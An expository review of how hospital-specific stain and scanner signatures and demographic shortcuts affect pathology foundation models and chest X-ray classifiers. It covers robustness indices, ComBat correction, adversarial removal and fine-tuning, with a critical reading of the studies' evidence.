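The color difference between hospitals in Camelyon17 comes from routine slide preparation and scanning, and was not added by researchers. A laboratory preserves each tissue sample, cuts it into thin sections and stains it, usually with hematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue or purple, and eosin, which turns most other structures pink. A scanner then digitizes the slide. Laboratories use different chemicals and staining times, and scanners differ in optics, resolution and color processing. Slides from one hospital therefore tend to share an appearance that is unrelated to the patients' diseases.

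Much recent pathology software builds on foundation models, large networks that developers train on many unlabelled tissue images and then reuse for different tasks. A slide is too large to process at once, so the model computes a representation for each of many small patches, and developers train a small classifier on those representations. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, examined how one such model, Phikon-v2, represents lymph-node patches from five Dutch hospitals. Patches from the three hospitals with the same type of scanner formed one cluster, and patches from each of the other two, which had different scanners, formed a separate cluster. The clusters were unrelated to whether the tissue contained cancer.

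Pretraining encourages models to encode hospital signatures because it uses no diagnoses. In a common procedure, the network is trained to give two crops of the same image matching representations. Both crops come from the same slide, so stain and scanner are reliable clues for matching them. Developers randomly change the crops' colors to make these clues less useful. However, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) note in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* that the usual changes were designed for everyday photographs and that researchers are still adapting them to tissue.

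The hospital's signature can become a shortcut when one hospital contributes mostly malignant samples and another mostly benign ones.

### The robustness index

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, introduced the robustness index to measure which of the two, biology or hospital, has more influence on a representation. For every patch, they find the $k$ patches with the most similar representations, using $k = 50$, and add up the matches over all patches:

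$$R_k = \frac{\text{number of neighbors with the same tissue or cancer type}}{\text{number of neighbors from the same hospital}}$$

Suppose a tumor patch from hospital A has ten nearest neighbors: four tumor patches from A, one tumor patch from B, three normal patches from A and two normal patches from B. Five neighbors share its diagnosis and seven share its hospital, so the index for this patch is 5/7, or 0.71.

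PathoROB, a public benchmark that Kömen, de Jong and colleagues built later, uses a different formula under the same name. It counts only neighbors that match in exactly one respect. If $SO$ is the number with the same biology from another hospital, and $OS$ the number with other biology from the same hospital, then

$$RI = \frac{SO}{SO + OS}$$

In the example, this is 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. For the same neighbors, the first index is above 1 exactly when the second is above 0.5, so the two agree on whether biology or hospital is the stronger influence. But a score of 0.9 means that the hospital dominates on the 2025 scale and that biology clearly dominates on PathoROB's. The indices also respond differently to added neighbors. Adding 40 tumor patches from A would raise the first index to 45/47, or 0.96, and leave the second at 0.25.

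De Jong and colleagues tested ten foundation models on 2,000 patches covering five cancer types and five hospitals. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Virchow and UNI2-h scored 0.93, UNI 0.88, Phikon 0.84 and Phikon-v2 0.74. De Jong and colleagues describe the ideal score as infinite, but some neighbors will come from the same hospital by chance, so a model that sorted patches perfectly by cancer type and ignored the hospital would score about 4 on this dataset.

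A simple classifier trained on Phikon-v2's representations identified the hospital with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83.0%. The hospital signature also contributed directly to errors. When De Jong and colleagues examined patches that a nearest-neighbor classifier had assigned to the wrong cancer type using Phikon-v2, the closest neighbors of the wrong type came from the patch's own hospital in more than 95% of cases, compared with 20% expected by chance.

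Kömen and colleagues extended the measurements to 20 models in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (*Nature Communications*, June 2026). According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of them work, the PathoROB benchmark contains about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centers and 28 biological classes. Classifiers could identify the hospital from the models' representations with 88% to 98% accuracy, and every model had robustness deficits. In one case, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital associated with healthy tissue in the training data. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) cites an earlier version of the study for index scores between 0.463 and 0.877. Models trained on more data tended to score higher.

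Aignostics, a company that partnered on the PathoROB benchmark, also develops foundation models and cites its PathoROB results as evidence for one of them, Atlas 2. The benchmark's code and data are public, so others can check such scores.

### Correcting colors and representations

The traditional remedy, stain normalization, edits the image before the model processes it. The widely used Macenko method separates each pixel's color into hematoxylin and eosin components and rescales both to match a reference slide. This can correct an overly strong pink, but not differences in focus, resolution or tissue preparation. *SemaNorm* (2026), which proposes a competing normalizer, reports that conventional normalization measurably shifts representations even in models that already tolerate stain differences, so it may alter more than color.

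Batch correction adjusts the representations instead. ComBat, a method developed for gene-expression data, treats each number $x$ in a representation as a sum of several effects:

$$x = \alpha + \beta y + \gamma_h + \delta_h\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\alpha$ is the overall level, $\beta$ the effect of the disease label $y$, $\gamma_h$ the shift caused by hospital $h$, and $\delta_h$ the hospital's effect on the size of the random variation $\varepsilon$. ComBat estimates the hospital's shift and scale and removes both. If it is run without the label, the term $\beta y$ drops out, and any difference in disease rates between hospitals becomes part of the estimated hospital effect.

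Suppose tumors raise one number in the representation by 2 and hospital B raises it by 1. The table shows the number's average in each group before and after a correction that subtracts each hospital's mean without using labels.

| | Normal, A | Tumor, A | Normal, B | Tumor, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| After, tumors in 50% of slides at both hospitals | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
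| After, tumors in 25% at A and 75% at B | −0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| After, tumors in 0% at A and 100% at B | 0 | none | none | 0 |

The correction completely removes the difference between hospitals when their tumor rates are equal, but overcorrects when the rates differ. In the unequal case, normal slides from hospital B had values 1 higher than those from hospital A before the correction and 1 lower after it. If all tumor slides come from one hospital and all normal slides from the other, the correction gives both groups the same value, which removes the disease signal.

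Giving ComBat the labels solves the problem in the third row, because it can then compare tumor and normal slides within each hospital. Labels do not help in the last row, because the difference of 3 between the hospitals could come entirely from the disease or entirely from the hospital, and there is no way to tell which from the data.

Kömen and colleagues tested both kinds of correction. BIFOLD reports that corrections without retraining the foundation model substantially reduced the risk of hospital-driven errors but did not eliminate it. Ebbert and Della Corte add that stain normalization and batch correction together did not eliminate the drop in performance across hospitals.

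### ComBat under rising correlation

The most detailed test of ComBat is in *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026), by Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues, who did not develop the method. They trained whole-slide classifiers on top of six unmodified foundation models, two trained on images paired with text (CONCH and KEEP) and four trained on images alone (Virchow2, UNI2, H-Optimus-1 and Kaiko). Each classifier used one of two aggregators, small networks that combine the representations of a slide's patches into one. ABMIL takes a weighted average of the patches, while TransMIL also models how patches relate to one another.

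Each of the four datasets had two diagnoses and slides from two hospitals. Carretero and colleagues selected training slides to strengthen the link between hospital and diagnosis in five steps, without changing the number of slides. They measured the link with Cramér's V, which is 0 when hospital and diagnosis are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other. In the ComBat example with two equally large hospitals, tumor rates of 25% and 75% correspond to a V of 0.5. The test slides always had a V of 0. Each result is an average over five divisions of the data and ten random selections of training slides.

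Their summary score, AUCC, is the area under the curve of balanced accuracy against V, where balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracies in the two classes. Since V runs from 0 to 1, AUCC is the average balanced accuracy over that range, and it can stay high even if accuracy collapses near a V of 1. A classifier whose balanced accuracy is 90% up to a V of 0.75 and then falls linearly to 50% at a V of 1 would still score 85%.

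Accuracy generally fell as the link grew stronger, so the hospital signature in the patches did carry over to predictions for whole slides. ComBat lowered the summary score in 34 of the 48 combinations of model, aggregator and dataset and raised it in 14, with an average change of −0.63 points. The effect varied by dataset:

| Dataset and task | Slides | Mean score without ComBat | Mean change with ComBat | Combinations improved |
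|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI4SKIN, benign or malignant skin tumors | 626 | 85.5 | −0.9 | 2 of 12 |
| CAMELYON16, lymph nodes with or without metastases | 399 | 61.7 | +1.6 | 9 of 12 |
| TCGA-BRCA, two types of breast cancer | 204 | 72.4 | −2.3 | 1 of 12 |
| TCGA-NSCLC, two types of lung cancer | 266 | 71.7 | −0.9 | 2 of 12 |

Half of the 48 changes were smaller than one point, and the paper gives no margins of error for them, so the largest losses are more informative. On TCGA-BRCA, ComBat lowered the scores of CONCH and KEEP by 5.3 points on average, compared with 0.8 points for the other four models. CONCH and KEEP had the weakest hospital signatures of the six and had held up well on this dataset without correction. Mean subtraction may explain their losses. If hospital B had no effect in the example, the third row of the table would be the same, so the correction would create a hospital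 difference where none had existed. This explanation is a conjecture, because the paper does not specify whether ComBat received the labels.

The choice of foundation model affected the score far more than the ComBat correction did. With ABMIL and no ComBat, CONCH averaged 85.0 across the four datasets and Kaiko averaged 67.3. Part of that gap may reflect differences in general accuracy, since the score combines accuracy with robustness. ABMIL scored 1.2 points higher than TransMIL on average.

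The test slides came from the same two hospitals as the training slides, so the experiment tests what happens when the correlation disappears, but not when the model moves to a new hospital. At a new hospital, ComBat would first need a batch of local slides to estimate the hospital's shift. If the disease's prevalence were different there, the estimate would be wrong in the same way as in the table.

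### Tests at held-out hospitals

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation*, tested on hospitals left out of classifier training. Macenko normalization made little difference to the foundation models' accuracy there and sometimes lowered it slightly. Adversarial removal with DANN, in which an adversary is trained to identify the hospital, generally lowered accuracy.

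They also trained classifiers on CAMELYON16 patches with all normal tissue from one hospital and all tumors from the other, then swapped the hospitals for testing. Without normalization, the foundation models' AUROC fell to nearly zero, meaning the classifiers almost always ranked normal patches above tumor patches. Macenko normalization raised the AUROC but did not fully solve the problem. In the same test on lung cancer, no foundation model reached an AUROC of 0.5, even with normalization.

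These comparisons come from the paper that introduced GLMP, a rival method whose AUROC on the reversed CAMELYON16 test was nearly perfect. GLMP sorts a slide's patches into clusters and instructs Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to describe each cluster's cell shapes and tissue structure but not its stain color or brightness. A text encoder then turns the descriptions into representations. The instructions specify which features count as biology, which a model cannot learn from fully confounded training data. But the CAMELYON16 data came from only 56 slides at two hospitals, and on lung cancer GLMP did worse with two openly available language models than with Gemini.

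*Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models* (Mengliang Zhang, 2025) reports a more favorable result for adversarial removal. Zhang left the foundation models unchanged and trained a small adaptor on top of each, using an adversary trained to identify the hospital. For UNI2-h, the AUROC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.96 to 0.51, close to chance, while accuracy in distinguishing two types of breast cancer stayed at 92%. For Phikon-v2, the AUROC fell only from 0.99 to 0.76.

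This test had no unseen hospital, because all patches came from the same four. Zhang also kept only patches for which the prediction of another foundation model, CONCH, matched the diagnosis with more than 80% confidence, and such patches are probably easier than average. The two studies are compatible, because an adaptor can hide the hospital from an adversary and preserve accuracy at familiar hospitals without improving accuracy at new ones.

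### Fine-tuning the foundation model

Two groups have tried to reduce the signature in the foundation model itself by training it a little further. Filiot and colleagues at the company Waiv fine-tuned ten models and raised the PathoROB index of every one, from 0.72 to 0.87 on average. None of the five hospitals in PathoROB's lymph-node data had contributed to the fine-tuning.

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) notes that Filiot and colleagues had not published their training objective, data or code as of September, so nobody else can apply their procedure. It presents an open alternative, SPECTRA, which uses a collection of 46 tissue types stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven scanners, so the collection shows nearly the same piece of tissue under 91 conditions.

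At each training step, SPECTRA picks two combinations of stain and scanner and 900 tissue locations. Given a patch from the first combination, the model must find the patch from the same location among the 900 from the second. All 900 candidates share one stain and scanner, so the model cannot use the hospital-like signature to tell them apart and has to compare the tissue. The method trains less than 5% as many parameters as the original model has. The selected versions had trained for only 100 to 200 steps.

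The table compares the five models that both groups fine-tuned. Each group evaluated its own method. Patho-Bench is a collection of slide-level tasks such as predicting mutations and grading tumors, and CPTAC is a subset of it. The Patho-Bench column gives changes in points on a mixed scale of 0 to 100, and the CPTAC column gives changes in AUROC.

| Model | Index before | Index after Waiv's method | Index after SPECTRA | Patho-Bench, Waiv's method | CPTAC, SPECTRA |
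|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 | +1.7 | +0.038 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 | +1.7 | +0.023 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 | +3.4 | +0.026 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 | +2.5 | +0.017 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 | +1.4 | +0.009 |

SPECTRA's index scores are somewhat inflated because its developers used the index to decide when to stop training. Still, the two methods reach nearly the same scores, which is good evidence that fine-tuning can reorganize a representation around tissue. *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features* (Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues, 2026) also reports fewer signs of dataset-specific information after training a small adapter with strong image alterations.

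Changing the classifier's training data may be simpler. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of seven AI models on soft-tissue tumors, found encouraging robustness in several foundation models, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied staining.

### Whether a higher index means fewer errors

The gains on Patho-Bench are not closely related to the gains in the index. GenBio-PathFM, another of Waiv's ten models, improved by 1.8 points although its index rose only from 0.89 to 0.92. Phikon-v2 improved by 1.7 points with an index gain ten times as large. Fine-tuning may therefore help partly for reasons unrelated to the hospital signature, such as additional training on tissue images.

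Filiot and colleagues report no trade-off between robustness and performance, which holds for their averages but not for every model. H0-mini's robustness index rose from 0.81 to 0.87, but its score fell by about one point in each of three patch classification tests.

The SPECTRA paper reports that calibration, the agreement between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, worsened for four of seven models after fine-tuning. Scores also fell in 20 of 21 comparisons on a classification task drawn from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), by an average of five points in those 20. TCGA combines slides from more than 140 institutions, and its site codes are perfectly linked to cancer type. The original models may therefore have scored well partly by recognizing the institution, in which case the drop would mean the method worked as intended. Fine-tuning may instead have erased useful biological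 information. The paper acknowledges that its experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Grisi and colleagues looked for a link between such measurements and later errors. They first identified a weakness in the PathoROB index, which counts a patch only if at least one of its nearest neighbors matches it in exactly one respect. On the lymph-node data, only 10% to 46% of patches qualified, depending on the model, so the models' scores were based on different sets of patches.

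Their alternative, the cross-confounder robustness margin (CRoMa), gives every patch a score. It takes the average distance $d_{SO}$ to the five nearest patches with the same biology from other hospitals, and the average distance $d_{OS}$ to the five nearest with different biology from the same hospital:

$$\text{CRoMa} = \frac{d_{OS} - d_{SO}}{d_{OS} + d_{SO}}$$

A positive score means that biology has more influence than the hospital. For example, if $d_{SO}$ is 0.2 and $d_{OS}$ is 0.3, the score is 0.2. Virchow2 and CONCH, the best of 20 models on the lymph-node data, each had a median score of 0.2, but 13% of patches in Virchow2 and 23% in CONCH scored zero or less. The worst model, Hibou-L, had a median of −0.44. Yet a nearest-neighbor classifier recognized tumors with 97% balanced accuracy using either CONCH or Hibou-L, so ordinary accuracy would not have revealed the difference.

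Grisi and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on data with an increasingly strong link between hospital and diagnosis. Models with higher CRoMa scores lost less of their accuracy. On three datasets, the rank correlation was 0.88 to 0.93 at the training hospitals and 0.64 to 0.85 at unseen ones. The PathoROB index predicted losses at the training hospitals about as well, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.92. On the lymph-node data, both measures ranked the models almost exactly by how hard it was to identify the hospital from their representations.

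This is the best evidence that the measurements matter for predictions, but it comes from CRoMa's developers, who state that the measure does not replace external validation. The outcome was the share of above-chance accuracy that a classifier lost as the link grew stronger, so a model that was inaccurate from the start could still score well if it lost only a small share.

Ebbert and Della Corte found a case where a more robust model was less accurate. They tested seven models on grading prostate cancer, training on eight slides and testing on the ninth. Virchow2, the top model on the 2025 index, mixed patches from different slides the most but tied for the lowest accuracy, 47.2%. Based on the paper's patch counts, always answering with the most common grade would be right about 46% of the time, so Virchow2 had learned little that carried over to a new slide. HistoEncoder, which was trained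 on prostate tissue, had the highest accuracy, 59.7%, although the slide was easiest to identify from its representations. The test is small, and all nine slides came from one hospital.

The correlations are also calculated across different models, which vary in size, training data and many other respects, so they do not establish that raising one model's index will reduce its errors. Establishing that would require training a diagnostic classifier on data from some hospitals and testing it on data from others, once with the original foundation model and once with the fine-tuned one. Neither fine-tuning paper reports such a test.

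## Tests of debiased medical image models at other hospitals

Researchers have tested ordinary and debiased chest X-ray models side by side at hospitals that supplied no training data, a comparison missing from the pathology studies. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) treated patients' age, sex and race as possible shortcuts. Networks can infer all three from an X-ray, and because disease rates differ between these groups, a model can use that information to raise its accuracy.

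The team, which included SubpopBench's creators, trained models on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 357,167 images from Boston. The four tasks were to detect fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, an enlarged heart, and the absence of any abnormality ("no finding"). For each task and each of four attributes (age, sex, race, and sex combined with race), they used six training procedures: ordinary training, resampling, GroupDRO, the adversarial method DANN, a variant called CDANN that takes the diagnosis into account, and parameter averaging, which targets no particular cue. With 12 settings and three random seeds for each combination, this made 3,456 models. All used DenseNet-121, an image network from 2017, so the results are weaker evidence about newer models.

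The outside data came from five collections: CheXpert from California, two from Maryland, one from Spain and one from Vietnam. Some lack labels for certain tasks or attributes, which leaves 42 combinations of collection, task and attribute. All outside results on race come from CheXpert, the only collection that has race labels.

### Smaller gaps at the training hospital

Yang and colleagues measured how often the model overlooked illness. For each disease, this was the share of patients with the disease whom the model missed. For "no finding", it was the share of patients with an abnormality whom the model declared healthy. The gap is the difference in this error rate between two groups of patients, such as those aged 80 to 100 and those aged 18 to 40. Because the patients being compared have the same label, the gap is also the difference in accuracy between the two groups.

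On held-out images from Boston, ordinary models had gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. The gap was about 20 points for an enlarged heart, and GroupDRO and DANN closed it with little change in AUROC. Removal methods also narrowed gaps in eye images, where ordinary models had a 43-point gap between age groups in detecting retinopathy. In skin images, ordinary models had gaps of under two points.

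Among models for "no finding", those with smaller error gaps tended to have larger calibration gaps, meaning that the accuracy of their stated probabilities differed more between patient groups. The correlation between the two gaps was −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex, −0.64 for race and −0.45 for sex combined with race. Models with smaller error gaps also had lower average precision.

The conflict between equal error rates and calibration is mathematical. Suppose 10% of younger and 30% of older patients have a disease, and a model flags 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy in both age groups. The error rates are equal, but 47% of the flagged younger patients have the disease, compared with 77% of the flagged older ones. If the model attaches the same probability to every flag, that probability is wrong for at least one age group. To output 47% and 77%, the model would need information about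 age, which the removal method is meant to take away.

*On Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Fair Chest X-ray Classification under Distribution Shift*, apparently an earlier version of the same study, therefore raises the question of whether removing such shortcuts helps at all. The answer depends partly on the disease. Yang and colleagues note that sex is a direct cause of breast cancer risk, so a model for that disease should rely on sex as much as its true effect warrants.

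### The same models elsewhere

Models with a high AUROC in Boston also tended to have a high AUROC on the outside data, but their gaps were less predictable. For each of the 16 pairs of task and attribute, Yang and colleagues correlated the models' gaps in Boston with their gaps elsewhere. For fluid and age, the correlation was 0.98, so models with a small gap in Boston also had a small one elsewhere. But the correlation was negative in five pairs, including −0.50 for a collapsed lung and sex combined with race, and positive but below 0.5 in three more. So in half of the pairs, a small gap in Boston was little or no reason to expect a small one at another hospital.

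A negative correlation does not prove that removal widened the outside gap, because the models differed in their other settings too. Some outside gaps are also very noisy. The Vietnamese collection has only about 44 images of a collapsed lung (0.7% of 6,354), and comparing the youngest and oldest adults would use just a few of them.

To find where an outside gap comes from, Yang and colleagues split it into parts:

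$$G_{\text{outside}} = G_{\text{home}} + \Delta_1 - \Delta_2$$

Here $G$ is the gap, and $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the changes in error rate for the two kinds of patient when the model moves. One of their examples is an ordinary model that learned "no finding" from CheXpert. On CheXpert, it declared sick women healthy about as often as sick men, with a gap of −0.1 points. On MIMIC-CXR, this error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, and the gap became 3.2 points. (The printed parts add up to 3.0, and rounding barely covers the difference.)

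A developer in California would have seen no reason to debias this model with respect to sex. More generally, the formula implies that debiasing at home is limited, because a method that reduces $G_{\text{home}}$ to zero still leaves the difference between $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$. That difference was a significant part of the outside gap in every case that Yang and colleagues broke down this way.

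### What must stay the same for a gap to stay closed

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, give a condition under which a model's error rates, and so any gap between them, carry over to a new site:

$$P(X \mid Y, A, \text{home}) = P(X \mid Y, A, \text{outside})$$

Here $X$ is the input, $Y$ the diagnosis and $A$ an attribute of the patient, such as age. The condition allows subpopulation shift, in which only the groups' shares change. It can fail if patients at one hospital seek help at a later stage of the disease than patients at another.

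Their dermatology example shows how many things can change at once. They trained an ordinary model on 12,024 cases from an American telemedicine service to recognize 26 common skin conditions, plus a category for everything else. They counted an answer as correct if the model's top three included the right condition. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on American patients and 12.86 on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

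Schrouff and colleagues then tested which parts of the data had shifted. To check the diagnoses, they compared how common each condition was after weighting the cases so that age and sex matched between the countries. Three of the 27 condition categories still differed significantly. The Colombian patients were also older, and the images differed even after weighting for age, sex and diagnosis. Among older women with one common condition, the median case had five photographs in Colombia and three in the United States.

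They also tried to correct an accuracy gap between age groups, using hospital records instead of images. The model used data from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care to predict whether the stay would exceed three days. They trained it on data from the general intensive-care units of a Boston hospital and tested it on data from the same hospital's cardiac units. The gap was about 7 points in both sets of units. They then adjusted the model's predictions to equalize error rates across age groups in the general units. The accuracy gap fell to 0.8 points there but rose to 11.4 points in the cardiac units.

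The rise probably occurred because the original model had performed relatively badly for patients aged 45 to 64 in the general units and relatively well for them in the cardiac units. A correction that favored this group would narrow the gap in the general units and widen it in the cardiac units. This correction adjusts a model's output rather than removing a shortcut from it, but a removal method tuned to close a gap at one site could fail in the same way.

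Yang and colleagues ran similar tests on their X-ray collections and found statistically significant shifts between sites for most patient groups. With so many images, even a tiny shift can be significant, so these tests do not show how large a shift must be before a gap reopens.

### Removing demographic information

One removal method, DANN, led to smaller gaps at the outside hospitals. For each training procedure, Yang and colleagues took the models whose AUROC in Boston was close to that of the best ordinary model and chose the one with the smallest gap there. They then measured how much its gap on the outside data exceeded that of the fairest model they could have picked using those data. Averaged over the 42 combinations, this excess was smallest for DANN, which did better than ordinary training.

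They reached a similar result when comparing eight rules for choosing a model using only data from Boston. One rule is to train a simple classifier to predict the patient's age, sex or race from each model's representation, then choose the model for which the classifier is least accurate. This rule led to smaller gaps at other hospitals than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston.

Both results are direct evidence of transfer, because the ordinary and debiased models had the same architecture, training data and number of settings tried, and neither training nor model selection used data from the outside hospitals. Developers can also act on the results before they have any outside data.

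The size of the advantage is less clear. Yang and colleagues show it in a plot and support it in the text with p-values of about $10^{-117}$ for DANN against ordinary training and $10^{-94}$ for the selection rule. They must have calculated these p-values from the 1,000 averages that they generated by bootstrapping (drawing repeated random samples from the same data). Their test compares the ranks of two sets of results, and if each set held only the 42 combinations, the smallest possible one-sided p-value would be about $6 \times 10^{-25}$. Drawing more bootstrap samples would make the p-values even smaller, with no new patient data.

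If each test compared 1,000 bootstrap averages with 1,000 others, the p-values imply that DANN had the smaller excess gap in about 80% of all pairs of averages, where 50% would mean no difference. By the same calculation, the selection rule had the smaller gap in about 76% of pairs, and a version of the rule that measures the classifier's AUROC instead of its accuracy did in only about 59%.

If the averages follow a bell curve, winning 80% of pairs corresponds to a difference of about 0.84 standard errors, while a one-sided test at the usual 5% level requires 1.64. This calculation treats the two methods' results as independent, although both were tested on the same 42 combinations. Comparing the methods within each combination could give a clearer answer. The evidence favors DANN but is far weaker than the p-values make it appear.

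DANN's success is also somewhat unexpected, for two reasons. It generally lowered accuracy at unseen hospitals in the pathology tests, where the cue was the hospital itself. It is also further than CDANN from meeting the same-label condition that Veitch and colleagues derive for cases where a disease changes an image.

The information in a representation predicts outside gaps better than the home gap does, possibly because a home gap can be small by coincidence. Suppose a disease is harder to see in older patients' images, so a model's miss rate is 10 percentage points higher for them. If the model also uses youth as a sign of health, it will miss more cases among the young, and the two errors may cancel out. The gap reopens at a hospital where either error differs in size. A model with little information about age cannot offset the first error in this way.

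In Boston, models that encoded more demographic information tended to have larger gaps between groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age with the "no finding" label and 0.59 for sex with the collapsed lung label. But a model can encode a cue without relying on it much, as Müller and Berens found after resampling.

Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, tried to hide demographic information without using demographic labels by randomly rotating, shearing, shrinking and warping the training images. With MIMIC-CXR, these distortions lowered the AUROC of networks trained to recognize race from 0.95 to 0.83 for identifying Black patients. The AUROC for recognizing sex barely changed, falling from 0.992 to 0.986.

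The effect on diagnosis was small. The table shows the average gap in error rate over ten X-ray findings, with 95% intervals.

| Attribute | Ordinary images | Distorted training images | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.055 (0.010 to 0.100) | 0.052 (0.007 to 0.097) | 5% |
| Age | 0.208 (−0.060 to 0.476) | 0.179 (−0.040 to 0.397) | 14% |
| Sex | 0.027 (−0.009 to 0.063) | 0.021 (−0.014 to 0.055) | 22% |

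Wang and colleagues give the relative reductions in their summary, but the gap for race shrank by only 0.3 percentage points, and the intervals overlap almost completely. The pattern also fits poorly with their explanation. The distortions made race much harder to detect, yet the gap for race barely moved. The gap for sex fell most in relative terms, although the distortions hardly hid sex. These figures describe patients from the training collection, so they show little about other hospitals.

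### How much accuracy a move costs

A model can become worse for everyone while the performance gap between patients stays small. *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* (Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues, 2024) measured this overall decline in ordinary models. The table gives the models' AUROC averaged over five X-ray findings.

| Training data | Tested on MIMIC-CXR | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on NIH (Maryland) |
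|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| CheXpert | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert | – | – | 0.77 |
| MIMIC-CXR and NIH | – | 0.69 | – |

The model trained on MIMIC-CXR lost 0.12 when tested on CheXpert, while the model trained on CheXpert lost only 0.02 when tested on MIMIC-CXR. Shortcuts alone are unlikely to explain this difference. CheXpert seems to be the harder test, since even the model trained on it scored only 0.79 there. The MIMIC-CXR model scored 0.06 lower than that model on CheXpert, which is half of its apparent loss. On MIMIC-CXR, the CheXpert model scored 0.08 lower than the local model, although its own score had hardly dropped.

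The change in a model's score between hospitals reflects both the harm from moving the model and the difference in difficulty between the two tests. A better baseline is the score of a model trained at the new hospital, although local shortcuts may inflate that score.

Adding a second hospital's data did not reliably help. Models trained on MIMIC-CXR and NIH together reached 0.69 on CheXpert, compared with 0.73 for MIMIC-CXR alone. Ong Ly and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to recognize the source of an image and then apply the shortcuts that work for that source. But the combined set had 172,562 images, fewer than half as many as MIMIC-CXR alone, which may also have lowered the score.

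They also propose a way to predict the loss without outside data. They shuffle the pixels of every X-ray, which destroys the anatomy but keeps the overall mix of bright and dark, and train a new model on the shuffled images. On MIMIC-CXR, this model had an AUROC of 0.63, or 0.13 above guessing. Subtracting 0.13 from the normal model's 0.85 gives 0.72, close to the 0.73 the normal model achieved on CheXpert.

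Across 13 datasets, including CT scans, heart tracings and written records, scores at the original site overestimated outside scores by 0.20 on average, while the corrected scores underestimated them by 0.04. But single predictions can be far off. For heart tracings, the method predicted 0.52, and the actual score was 0.70. Brightness can also be a real sign of disease, and a shortcut with a particular shape, such as a letter in the corner, may barely change the mix of bright and dark. Ong Ly and colleagues did not test any removal method, so their results show how large the problem is but not whether debiasing would reduce it.

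### A penalty on confident scores

Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Spectral decoupling for training transferable neural networks in medical imaging*, did compare a removal method with a standard one on data from other centers. Spectral decoupling needs no cue labels. It adds a penalty on the network's raw score $f_\theta(x)$, the number that the network converts into a probability:

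$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2} f_\theta(x_i)^2\Big]$$

The penalty is meant to stop the network from learning only an easy cue. Once a network uses a shortcut to give a sick patient a raw score of 5, which corresponds to a 99.3% probability of disease, the loss is close to zero and the example has almost no further influence on training. The penalty keeps raw scores low, so the example keeps influencing training and the network has more chance to learn other features.

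Spectral decoupling helped most on images that differed most from the training data. Pohjonen and colleagues trained networks to detect prostate cancer on tissue slides and compared spectral decoupling with weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters. On four test sets, ordered from most to least similar to the training data, spectral decoupling improved accuracy by 0.35, 1.0, 3.6 and 9.5 percentage points. The last set came from a different medical center. Macenko stain normalization raised the accuracy of the networks trained with weight decay by 7.5 points on that set, but they were still less accurate than networks that used spectral decoupling without normalization.

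On COVID-19 X-rays, the method did not prevent shortcut learning. Pohjonen and colleagues first trained networks on positive and negative images from similar sources. They then added a large collection of negative images from a single hospital, which made the source of an image a strong clue to the diagnosis. Although the training set grew more than tenfold, AUROC on outside data fell by about 0.07 both with spectral decoupling and without it. (Their article contradicts itself about which method scored higher, but the declines are nearly the same either way.)

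Pohjonen and colleagues acknowledge that the gains may come entirely from tolerance to changes in image appearance. That would explain both results, since the prostate slides differed in staining, while the added X-rays created a new link between source and disease. In a simulation, spectral decoupling did reduce reliance on a planted cue, raising accuracy from 75.2% to 83.7%. Networks trained without the cue reached 87.5%. But the improvement required extensive tuning on the test set, and small changes to the settings removed much of it.

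### Shortcuts that both hospitals share

The COVID-19 data also show how a model can pass an outside test for the wrong reasons. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a kind of dataset that many developers used early in the pandemic. It combined 408 positive images, mostly from figures in publications and from websites, with 112,120 negative images from a single American hospital. Networks trained on it did very well on held-out images but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

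The networks had learned some plainly irrelevant features, such as the style of the small markers that indicate left and right on X-rays, which differed between the sources. In one pair of images, DeGrave and colleagues moved the marker from a positive image onto a negative one, and the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold. Simpler networks lost as much performance on outside data. The loss also persisted when the researchers counted only patients whose X-rays a radiologist judged to show signs of the disease, so a difference in what "positive" meant is an unlikely cause.

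Adversarial removal of the source would not work on such data, because source and diagnosis are perfectly linked.

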